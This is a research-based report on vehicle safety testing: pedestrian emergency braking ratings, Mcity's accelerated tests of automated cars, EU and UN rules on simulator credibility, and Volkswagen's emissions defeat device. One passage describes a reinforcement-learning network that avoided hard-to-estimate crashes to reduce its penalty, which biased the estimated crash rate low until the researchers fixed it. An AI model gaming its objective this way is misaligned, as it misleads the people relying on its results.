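| Speed limit up to 25 mph | −32% | −55% to +2% | Yes |
| Speed limit 30–35 mph | −34% | −54% to −5% | Only with the standing adult |
| Speed limit 40–45 mph | −22% | −45% to +19% | No |
| Speed limit 50 mph or more | +32% | −30% to +150% | No |
| Car not turning | −34% | −49% to −13% | Yes |
| Car turning | +10% | −29% to +68% | No |

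Cicchino found no benefit on unlit roads at night, on the fastest roads or in turns, and the track test had left out all three. *Re-evaluating Automatic Emergency Braking*, a comment from researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, also notes that automatic braking has room to improve in situations that safety tests don't cover.

But the test had also left out lit streets at night, where the reduction was about as large as in daylight. A system may or may not work in conditions that a test leaves out.

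Only about 70 of the 646 crashes happened on unlit roads at night and about 50 on the fastest roads, so the intervals are very wide and the increases in the table don't show that the system causes crashes. However, the system's effect differed significantly between unlit roads and daylight, and between turning and not turning. The differences between fast and slow roads were not quite significant, so the evidence about speed is weaker.

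When Cicchino excluded all three conditions, the reduction in pedestrian crashes rose to 45% with one method and 49% with the other. The overall reduction, about 27%, therefore depends on where and when people drive, and should be smaller in a county with many unlit rural roads.

These gaps matter most for deaths. About 36% of fatal pedestrian crashes in 2020 happened on unlit roads in the dark, compared with 14% of pedestrian crashes of all severities. Cicchino estimated reductions of 21% and 3% in crashes with serious or fatal injuries, but neither differed significantly from zero. Braking too late to avoid a crash at high speed may not help much. She cites an estimate that the risk of severe injury is 90% for an impact at 48 mph and still 75% at 41 mph.

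A broader track test could have predicted at least two of the weak spots. Cicchino cites 2019 tests in which the American Automobile Association found that the systems struggled in the dark and when the car was turning. IIHS had the equipment to test for these failures, but its protocol didn't include those conditions.

The main purpose of a rating is to rank cars, but Cicchino compared cars with and without the system, not superior-rated cars with basic-rated ones. A buyer still couldn't tell whether a better rating meant fewer crashes.

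A Swedish study, *Effects on crash risk of automatic emergency braking systems* (Kullgren, Amin and Tingvall, 2023), found a smaller effect and also reported no reduction in darkness. Its overall estimate was an 8% lower crash risk, according to US DOT's *Swedish Study Found Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Systems Reduced Crash Risk* (2024). The gap between 8% and 27% is a reason not to apply either figure to another country's cars and roads.

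### The night test

To prepare a night test, IIHS ran eight small SUVs through the daytime scenarios on a covered track in full darkness. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that performance generally fell enough that a superior rating would have dropped to advanced with high beams and to basic with low beams. The exception was a Volkswagen that relied on radar alone, which did as well in the dark as in daylight but had the worst daylight performance of the eight.

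Neither the sensors nor the headlights explained the other results, so a buyer could not have worked out the ranking from the specifications. Two models with only cameras did about as well as three with cameras and radar. A Toyota C-HR did best of all with low beams, even when it had headlights that IIHS rated poor.

IIHS introduced night ratings later in 2022, and few vehicles did well at first. FenderBender's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that most vehicles rated advanced avoided the dummy at up to 25 mph with high beams but struggled with low beams. None of them avoided the standing adult at 37 mph. Vehicles that earned no credit slowed little or not at all. The test now includes runs with both low and high beams, and IIHS adjusts the scores of cars that switch between them automatically, according to its *Front crash prevention*.

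At least one manufacturer has improved its system considerably. In the early trials in the dark, a 2019 Subaru Forester did about as well as a 2020 Honda CR-V. The 2023 Forester earned a superior night rating, while the 2023 CR-V earned only an advanced one. But in NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models, the systems still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

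Better track results don't yet show that fewer people are being hit at night. In January 2025 IIHS still described the effect of automatic braking on dark roads as negligible, but that finding came from cars built before the night test. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* analyses 5,894 IIHS trials of 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023, but the trials used dummies and don't measure changes in real crashes.

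Repeating Cicchino's study on newer cars will be difficult. Automatic braking is now standard on almost all new light vehicles in the US, so few recent models come in a version without it. Researchers could instead compare cars with good and bad night ratings, which would also test whether the ratings predict crashes. But those would be different models with different drivers, so it would be harder to attribute a difference in crash rates to the braking.

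### Reflective clothing

IIHS then varied the dummy's clothing, which in its standard test is always a black shirt and blue trousers. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests in which an adult dummy crossed the path of three 2023 car models travelling at 25 mph. The dummy wore four different outfits: black clothing, white clothing, a reflective jacket with black trousers, and black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothing. The table gives the average speed reduction with low beams, where 100% means that the car stopped in time.

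| Model | Light on the crosswalk | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
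| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across all runs, the CR-V hit the dummy 84% of the time and the CX-5 88%. The Forester hit it once. Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips, which help human drivers recognise a moving person. At 20 lux, the CX-5 lost 84% of its speed without the strips and none with them. More light didn't always help, since the CR-V slowed more for white clothing at 10 lux than at 20.

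The night ratings correctly ranked the Forester above the CR-V, and the Forester did better with every outfit. The CX-5 had no night rating, so this comparison covers only two cars. The CR-V's advanced rating did not indicate that the car would not slow for a reflective jacket in any of the lighting conditions.

IIHS doesn't know why the strips caused trouble or how many other systems have the same problem. The experiment used black clothing with added strips, while real safety clothing is usually bright orange or yellow, so it doesn't show how the cars would respond to a road worker. The results do support the PAVIN fog researchers' objection to testing with a single type of dummy.

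### Tuning to the test

Manufacturers know in advance what the dummy will do. AutoInformed's *US Insurance Industry Group to Test Emergency Braking* reports that IIHS gave them the protocol before it launched the daytime ratings. The protocol also names the company that makes the dummies. A manufacturer can raise its score by building a system that detects people better, or by adjusting the system until it brakes reliably for this dummy at the test speeds. Engineers may do the second unintentionally, because they need a practice target and the official dummy is the obvious choice.

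Fixed thresholds also encourage tuning to the test. A warning 2.1 seconds before impact earns a full point, while one at 2.0 seconds earns nothing, though a driver would hardly notice the difference. Such tuning differs from cheating on emissions tests, where software detected the test and changed how the car ran. A tuned braking system behaves the same way on the track and on the road, but pedestrians on the road differ from those in the test.

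Tuning to the standard dummy does not explain the clothing results well. A system tuned that way should do well with dark clothing, but the CR-V did badly with a dummy dressed in black. It seems to have a more general weakness in low light. The reflective strips may have confused the sensors for reasons unrelated to the test.

A more direct check would be to repeat the official test with small changes that shouldn't matter, such as a speed of 30 km/h or a dummy of a different build in a green coat. If a superior-rated car did much worse, that would suggest much of its score came from tuning to the official test. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar check on robot benchmarks, using new starting positions. IIHS could also keep some variants secret, though manufacturers would then find it harder to prepare for the test or dispute a bad result.

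### In defence of a simple test

A published test gives engineers a target and lets buyers compare cars. In 2019 IIHS made a good pedestrian rating a requirement for its main safety awards. Pedestrian braking was then available on three in five of the vehicles it tested, and one in five earned a superior rating. Two years later, pedestrian braking was available on nearly nine in ten, and nearly half of the systems tested were rated superior. The test doesn't explain all of the increase, because about a third of 2019 models already had the system as standard and another third offered it as an option.

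Wider use can prevent as many crashes as better performance. If a system prevents 27% of pedestrian crashes and 60% of cars have it, crashes fall by about 16%. Crashes would fall by about 24% if 90% of cars had the same system, or if 60% of cars had one that prevented 40% of crashes. Cicchino calculated that if every vehicle had the systems in her study, they could have spared more than 23,000 of the roughly 82,000 pedestrians injured or killed in the US in 2019. The daytime test helped promote this technology even though it didn't include darkness or turns.

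Manufacturers also have a reason not to make the system brake as readily as possible. During a turn, the software can't easily judge whether the driver, who is already steering, is about to avoid the pedestrian. Drivers who experience needless braking may stop trusting the system or switch it off. The IIHS protocol has no run in which the car should keep going, so it can't reveal a system that brakes too often. NHTSA has been investigating false braking in heavy trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints about certain Freightliners, some of which stopped completely in a traffic lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*.

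### The federal rule

IIHS ratings are voluntary, but Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, requires automatic braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks. The systems must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness, which the original IIHS test left out. They must apply the brakes at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead but only up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, so the pedestrian requirement excludes the fastest driving. They must also avoid contact in a set of track tests at increasing speeds.

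At the time, NHTSA called the technology mature enough to require and expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, according to the announcement in CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Finalizes Key Safety Rule To Reduce Crashes & Save Lives* (2024). Manufacturers disagreed and petitioned the agency to reconsider. In its reply, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the agency corrected an error in the test with a hidden pedestrian and denied most of the other requests. The manufacturers' trade group called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers, raise prices and do little for safety. The group went to court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

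On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. In NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, its administrator said, "The technology has not progressed as much as expected." The agency fears that manufacturers could not certify some vehicles in time, and so could not sell them. Almost every new car already has automatic braking, but some could still fail because the rule requires a car to avoid hitting the dummy, while IIHS gives partial credit for slowing down.

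Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) opposes the extension. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group as calling it "an unnecessary delay". The group finds it especially puzzling because the same department is speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

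The proposal would also clarify how much a car's speed may vary from the set speed during a test, and add a procedure to check that the system detects its own malfunctions and alerts the driver. It would keep the requirement that the system work in the dark. NHTSA is asking for data on false braking, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment. Until the agency adopts a final version, the 2029 deadline still applies.

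## A real car on a test track among simulated traffic

IIHS's test uses one dummy that follows a known path, but a self-driving car in a city has to deal with many drivers at once who react to one another. No track operator can safely stage that with real vehicles. At Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track in Ann Arbor, researchers drive a real automated car around the track among simulated vehicles.

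### The real car and the virtual drivers

Mcity opened in July 2015, and its director calls it the first proving ground of its kind for connected and automated vehicles (Liu, 2023, in *Safety Assessment for Highly Automated Vehicles*). It includes a 1,000-foot urban main road, six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*).

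*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a Lincoln MKZ connected to a traffic simulator and driven by Autoware, an open-source self-driving program. Radio units beside the test track send the car's position to the simulator, which places a copy of the car in a digital twin of the track. The simulator computes each virtual vehicle's next move and sends the new positions back to the car. Autoware then plans around the virtual vehicles as if they were real, but hitting one causes no damage. The average delay is 33 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels about 45 centimetres.

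| Part of the test | Real or simulated | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres, brakes, steering and road surface | Real | The test can reveal a car that takes longer to stop than its planner expects |
| Onboard computer and planning software | Real | The test can reveal a decision that comes too late |
| Detection of other vehicles | Bypassed, because the software receives their exact positions | The test misses a camera's failure to notice a grey car |
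| Other drivers | Simulated | The test misses any behaviour the traffic model leaves out, such as waving the car through |

The platform can also draw virtual vehicles into the car's camera images. However, both teams sent Autoware the virtual vehicles' positions directly when they tested it among virtual traffic, so their results cover the car's decisions and control but not its ability to detect other vehicles.

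### Making crashes common and correcting for it

RAND calculated that showing a car is as safe as a human driver takes hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving. The Mcity researchers make dangerous situations much more common, then correct the result with importance sampling.

Let $x$ stand for everything the other drivers do during one test. In ordinary traffic it has probability $P(x)$, and in the altered traffic it has probability $q(x)$. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. After $n$ tests in altered traffic, the estimated crash rate in ordinary traffic is

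$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Each test is weighted to correct for how often the altered traffic produces its situation. If the altered traffic produces a situation a thousand times as often as real traffic does, each crash in that situation counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one ordinary test out of 10,000, and the car crashes in 10% of these cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one per 100,000 tests. The tester now makes the cut-in happen in half of all tests, so each cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 tests there will be about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes, and the estimate is

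$$\frac{50 \times 0.0002}{1{,}000} = 0.00001$$

which is the true rate. Its standard error is about 14% of the rate. Equally precise testing in ordinary traffic would take more than five million tests.

The method is unbiased, so its estimates are right on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but a single experiment can still mislead. Suppose the car also has a fault that makes it crash once in 100,000 tests without any cut-in. This doubles its true crash rate, but only about 500 of the 1,000 tests have no cut-in, so there is a 99.5% chance that the fault never appears. The tester would then report half the true rate, with a misleadingly narrow margin of error. In the remaining 0.5% of experiments, one crash with a weight of about 2 would make the estimate about 100 times too high. The speed-up therefore depends on knowing beforehand roughly which situations are dangerous for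 this car.

### Altering one vehicle at a time

A real drive contains thousands of decisions by many drivers, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all the decisions the tester alters. With ten altered decisions, each with a ratio of either 0.5 or 2, the weight could range from about 0.001 to about 1,000. A few heavily weighted crashes would dominate the average.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this by altering very few decisions. At each moment, their program considers every manoeuvre $u$ open to each nearby vehicle in the current situation $s$. It multiplies the probability that a human driver would make the manoeuvre by the probability that it would lead to a crash:

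$$V(u|s) = P(u|s) \times P(\text{crash}|s,u)$$

The program can't look inside the car's software, so it estimates the second factor with a simple stand-in model of the car. It then adds up $V$ over each vehicle's possible manoeuvres to get a total $C$. Only the vehicle with the highest total may behave abnormally, and only if its total is above a threshold. The program draws that vehicle's next manoeuvre from

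$$q(u|s) = \varepsilon P(u|s) + (1-\varepsilon)\frac{V(u|s)}{C(s)}$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.5, the vehicle drives normally half the time and otherwise favours manoeuvres that are both plausible and dangerous. The normal driving also limits the weights, because $q$ is never less than half of $P$ and so no single ratio $P/q$ can exceed 2. A poor stand-in model makes the test less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate.

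Feng and colleagues tried this on a simulated highway with two simulated self-driving cars. They altered less than 2% of the manoeuvres made near each car. The estimates matched those from ordinary simulated traffic but took about 500 times fewer tests for one car and 6,000 times fewer for the other. The method also ranked the two cars correctly within the simulation, with one crash per 1.54 million miles for the safer car and one per 513,000 miles for the other.

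### What dense reinforcement learning adds

The 2021 method used a fixed value of $\varepsilon$ and hand-made rules. The 2023 study instead trained a neural network to set the probability that the chosen vehicle would make its dangerous move at each moment. The training used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program according to the rewards its actions bring.

Ordinary reinforcement learning works badly here because only crashes carry a reward or penalty, and almost nothing that happens on a road affects whether there is a crash. Random variation hides the few moments that are useful for learning. Dense reinforcement learning removes the moments when no nearby vehicle could make a crash more likely, and joins the rest as if they were consecutive. In a trial where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The dense version learned the task, while the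 ordinary version made no progress.

Feng and colleagues wanted to estimate the crash rate, not to cause as many crashes as possible, so they penalised the network for crashes with large weights, which make the estimate unstable. But if the network also generated its own training data, it could reduce the penalty by avoiding crashes that were hard to estimate, and the estimated crash rate would be too low. This happened in one of their experiments. They prevented it by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that made the dangerous move 1% of the time.

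### Where the factor of 100,000 comes from

Feng and colleagues report that their method makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The table gives the number of tests needed for a 90% confidence interval that extends 30% on either side of the estimate.

| Setting | Altered traffic | Ordinary traffic | Approximate speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 91,000 | 190 million | 2,100 |
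| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1,800 | 1.7 million | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 3,760 | 8.9 million | 2,400 |
| Real car on a highway track near Ann Arbor | 156 | 25 million | 160,000 |
| Real car at Mcity | 117 | 21 million | 180,000 |

The evidence is strongest for the two-lane highway, because the researchers also ran 234 million simulated tests in ordinary traffic. These produced only about 37 crashes, but the rates of the different crash types agreed with the weighted estimates within the margin of error.

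Nobody drove a real car around Mcity 21 million times. For a crash rate $p$, the number of ordinary tests needed for this precision is about

$$\left(\frac{1.645}{0.3}\right)^2 \times \frac{1}{p} \approx \frac{30}{p}$$

so 21 million tests correspond to a rate of about 1.4 crashes per million. The track speed-ups therefore rest on the crash rates that the accelerated tests themselves produced. The researchers also used simpler virtual drivers on the tracks, because the full traffic model would have required around 10,000 laps. The factor of about 1,000 from simulation is better supported than the factor of 100,000 from the tracks.

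### The model of ordinary driving

All the weights depend on $P$, the model of how people normally drive. If real drivers cut in twice as often as they do in the model, each crash after a cut-in gets half the weight it should. Running more tests would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error.

A manoeuvre to which the model gives zero probability never appears in the test. Even if a tester staged it and the car crashed, the crash would have a weight of zero. The 2021 model came from recordings of dry highways in daylight, and its vehicles could not brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, about half of what a car can do in an emergency. A self-driving car that follows too closely to cope with a full emergency stop could therefore do well in this traffic.

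Later models have matched real crash statistics more closely. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) simulated a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor. A neural network trained on recorded traffic proposes each vehicle's movements, and another network corrects movements that would cause a collision. The simulator occasionally skips this correction, so vehicles may crash. In about 15,000 simulated hours, there were 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The mix of crash types and severities also resembled that in five years of police reports.

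The match is less impressive than it looks, because Yan and colleagues adjusted how often the simulator skips the correction until the results fitted the real crash statistics. The traffic model for the whole of Mcity was also tuned to crash data. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make each virtual driver occasionally fail to notice one of the six nearest vehicles, then adjust the frequency of different human errors until the simulated crash types match the real ones. The tuned model produces 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records.

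A stronger check would tune the model on some intersections and then predict the crashes at others. This may be possible, because CCAT (2023), a transport research centre at the university, reports that the data for Mcity's simulations come from sensor-equipped intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit. The check would still cover only how people drive around one another, and Yan and colleagues point out that people may drive differently around an automated car.

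### The Mcity Safety Assessment Program

Mcity has been developing an independent safety test for years. Mcity (2019) proposed an early version, the ABC Test, after fatal crashes in 2018 involving an Uber test vehicle and a Tesla. The current programme has two parts: staged situations that resemble a driving test, and a drive through the altered traffic. In late 2023 the company May Mobility provided a shuttle, identical to those it planned to run in Detroit, for several months of testing, according to Michigan Engineering's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023). In an opinion piece for The Hill, Mcity staff asked the car industry and NHTSA to support such tests.

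The first part covers 14 skills and has been called the Behavioral Competency Test since October 2026. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) calls it by its earlier name, the Driver Licensing Test. For cases where another vehicle cuts in, the researchers calculate how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision and compare this with human braking in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They leave out trivial and impossible cases and choose more of the difficult ones. The car attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it crashes once.

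Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills in simulation. The table gives a selection.

| Skill | Cases | Attempts that ended in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |
| Respond to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Respond to a left-turning vehicle | 99 | 56% |
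| Respond to an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane | 51 | 71% |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |

These percentages show where Autoware is weak, but they don't predict how often it would crash in ordinary traffic, because the cases are deliberately difficult. A test that put pedestrians only at crosswalks would have missed Autoware's worst result.

The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate. Liu and colleagues ran about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity in altered traffic and estimated one crash every 332 miles. They compare this with a human rate of one every 333,000 miles. Autoware received the exact positions of other vehicles, so it would probably have crashed more often with real sensors. The human figure comes from crash records, which omit many minor collisions, but that can hardly explain a thousandfold difference.

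This crash rate is also much higher than the earlier result at Mcity, which implied about 1.4 crashes per million tests. Even if each of those tests covered only a quarter of a mile, the new rate would be about 500 times higher. The two studies used different versions of Autoware and different virtual drivers, and their results don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

The laps also revealed specific faults in Autoware. When a virtual vehicle edged into a small roundabout at the wrong moment, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it. Autoware also kept going when it had right of way, even if another driver was clearly not going to stop, which led to several crashes. At one green light, it stopped in the middle of a left turn for a vehicle facing a red light because its prediction software did not account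 for traffic lights, a limitation already listed in Autoware's manual.

Liu and colleagues then drove the Lincoln around the real track among virtual vehicles and saw crashes like those in the simulation. In one, the car braked for a vehicle running a red light but still hit it. So these kinds of failure still occurred with real brakes and delays. But the track laps used the same virtual drivers and exact positions as the simulation, so the agreement is not evidence that the drivers or the positions are realistic.

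For the Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5, low robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child into its path, and the Tesla had to detect them with its own cameras. It passed all ten cases, five with a left-turning car and five with a child crossing away from a crosswalk. Autoware had failed tests of both skills in simulation, but it faced 132 cases. Ten passes can't rule out a failure rate of up to 26% for the Tesla.

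None of these tests shows how well the programme predicts crashes on public roads. Researchers could find out by testing several systems that already have long road records and comparing the estimated crash rates with the real ones. That would also show whether the test ranks the systems correctly.

Developers can use the same kind of traffic for training. Mcity's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that adding near misses to simulated training data improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in a test at Mcity. Liu and colleagues argue that their test is hard to game because the traffic is random and no two laps are alike. A car can't memorise the laps, but it could still learn in training how the virtual drivers tend to behave, for example after failing to notice a nearby vehicle. Testing the car with a separate traffic model would show how much of its improvement carries over to drivers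 it hasn't trained with.

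## What regulators ask before a simulation counts as evidence

The crash rates estimated at Mcity depend on virtual drivers that the researchers tuned themselves. A regulator who received such a rate from a car maker would first have to decide how far to trust the simulator. The United Nations and the European Union have written rules for that decision.

### Why the UN method combines several kinds of evidence

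The UN rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on common technical rules. In June 2021 the forum adopted a master document for testing automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM)* (2021). The method combines several kinds of evidence, each making up for a weakness in the others.

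| Part | Weakness in the other parts that it covers | Its own weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario catalogue | Testers might otherwise choose only situations that are easy to stage | Nobody can list every situation |
| Simulation | Track and road tests are too slow or dangerous for thousands of variations | The program may model the world wrongly |
| Track tests | A simulator may have the wrong brakes, sensors or delays | Few situations and no ordinary traffic |
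| Road tests | Simulated and staged traffic lacks the variety of real traffic | Dangerous events are rare and nobody can repeat them exactly |
| Audit of the maker's safety management | Tests don't show how the maker will handle later faults and software updates | Good procedures don't guarantee a good product |
| Monitoring in use | All the other evidence comes from before large-scale use | Some failures come to light only after they have hurt someone |

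The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) mentions one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible target. By the rule of three, a hundred vehicles would have to drive day and night for 34 years without a death to demonstrate that rate with road tests alone.

### The UN and EU rules in December 2026

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted the same rules for automated driving under two treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the countries voting under the 1958 treaty were unanimous. Those countries recognise one another's approvals, so a maker whose vehicle is approved in one can sell it in the others without further checks.

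The version under the 1958 treaty, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. (In June, WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected this to take "roughly one month", which the notice rules out.)

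The United States, Canada and China voted under the other treaty, from 1998, which has no mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that after the vote, each country is expected to start adding some or all of the rules to its own law, and must notify the forum if it can't. So the vote alone doesn't change what American car makers have to do.

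Under both versions, makers must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), adds that authorities would judge whether a simulator suits its purpose and could demand audits, demonstrations or more tests. The drafts contain few strict test methods or pass marks. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said they rely more on the maker's safety management, monitoring in use and the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

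The EU regulation, in force since September 2022, is more specific. It covers driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a fixed route, as well as cars that park themselves. Manufacturers may use simulation, especially for situations that are hard to stage, but they must compare its results with physical tests. The authority must also carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, so simulation can't be the only basis for approval.

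One of these tests, unlike the IIHS pedestrian test, checks for needless braking. The vehicle must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

So far, makers have been able to register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift this limit for automated parking. It adds tests, such as whether a vehicle stops for a small object just beyond the bottom of a ramp, but leaves the rules on simulation unchanged.

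### How a maker shows that a simulator is credible

The EU regulation calls this process a credibility assessment. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) explains how to carry it out. The guidance is voluntary and draws heavily on work from NASA and aviation, where engineers already use simulation to certify aircraft.

The maker first documents the simulator's purpose and limits. A simulator built for dry roads, for example, can't support a claim about driving on snow. The maker also states how much of the approval depends on the simulator's results. Using a simulator to choose difficult cases to test on the track requires less proof than using it to replace a track test.

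The next step is verification, which checks that the program calculates what its designers intended. Simulators advance in small time steps, and a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in a step of a tenth of a second. If halving the step noticeably changes the simulated braking distance, the step was too long. The maker also varies inputs such as tyre grip to find which affect the result most and so need the most careful measurement.

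Validation then compares the simulator with the real world. Engineers might check the simulated brakes and sensors separately before testing the whole vehicle. They compare measurements such as position, speed and when braking starts, across as much of the intended range of conditions as possible.

The maker also has to estimate the uncertainty in the results. Some of it is random, since the same car doesn't stop at exactly the same point each time. The rest comes from not knowing some inputs exactly, such as the grip of a road, and better measurements can reduce it. One way to combine the two is to run the simulation thousands of times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges. If the results vary widely, the maker has to leave a larger safety margin.

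Finally, the maker has to store every simulator version used for approval and link each result to the version and settings that produced it. Otherwise, it could validate one version and submit results from another. It also has to document the training of the people who validate and use the simulator, because they need to recognise unrealistic results.

The authority reviews all this documentation and may run its own physical tests. Ciuffo and colleagues also treat a real car driving among virtual vehicles as a form of virtual testing, so a maker submitting results from a set-up like Mcity's would have to show that the virtual drivers were credible.

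### Choosing a tolerance for a simulated cut-in

Suppose a driverless car is travelling 50 km/h faster than a car that moves into its lane. The EU regulation doesn't require it to avoid every such collision. It sets a minimum time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed, and requires the car to cope with any cut-in above it. The values in the regulation follow

$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

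Here *v* is the difference in speed (13.9 metres per second), *β* is the strongest braking (6 metres per second squared), *ρ* is the 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and *τ* is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. The result is 1.41 seconds, or a gap of about 19.5 metres. The regulation assumes much gentler braking for vehicles with standing passengers and requires them to avoid only cut-ins above 3.05 seconds.

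In this invented example, the maker now simulates a cut-in with a gap of 19.5 metres. The simulated car uses up 18.0 metres of the gap before it slows to the other car's speed. In five track runs, the real car uses up 18.4, 18.6, 18.9, 19.1 and 19.3 metres. It never hits the target, but the simulated distance is 4.6% shorter than the track average.

The simulator would pass with a tolerance of 5% but fail with one of 3%. A high correlation between its results and those from the track wouldn't show that it passes, because the simulator could still have a constant error.

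A simulator with a 5% tolerance could also miss a collision. If it predicted 18.8 metres for a car that needed 19.7, its error would be within the tolerance, but the real car would hit the other one. To prevent this, the maker could count a simulated run as safe only if at least a metre of the gap remained, plus a margin for variation between real runs.

The same tolerance may not work at other speeds. Suppose the simulator leaves out a computing delay of 0.05 seconds. At a speed difference of 50 km/h, the delay uses up another 0.7 metres, or 3.6% of the gap. At 10 km/h it uses up 0.14 metres, but the minimum gap is 1.3 metres, so the error is about 10%. A maker that validated its simulator only at high speed would miss this larger error.

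The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to choose a tolerance and justify it for the purpose of the test. Ciuffo and colleagues consider it practically impossible to set meaningful thresholds for every kind of simulator, which is why the assessment also covers code, staff and documentation.

### When Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

A physical test can also mislead if the product behaves differently during the test than in normal use. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide were affected.

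In the official test, the car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. The test was easy to recognise because the wheels turned but the steering wheel hardly moved. According to the agency's notice of violation, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The car ran its emissions controls fully if these matched the test, but on the road it switched to a setting that made them less effective.

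Researchers at West Virginia University had found the gap a year earlier by driving cars with portable measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit. All three models had been certified to the same standard, so the laboratory result did not predict which car was cleaner on the road or by how much.

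The European Commission was already preparing a road test, because many other diesel cars emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a drive in ordinary traffic with portable equipment attached to the exhaust. No two drives have the same traffic or speeds, so software can't simply detect the test from a known pattern.

The new test also needed a tolerance. At first, a diesel car could emit 168 milligrams per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. Lawmakers later reduced this to 120 milligrams, 1.5 times the limit. The first tolerance allowed for measurement error in the portable equipment and gave carmakers time to adapt, while the second covered only measurement error.

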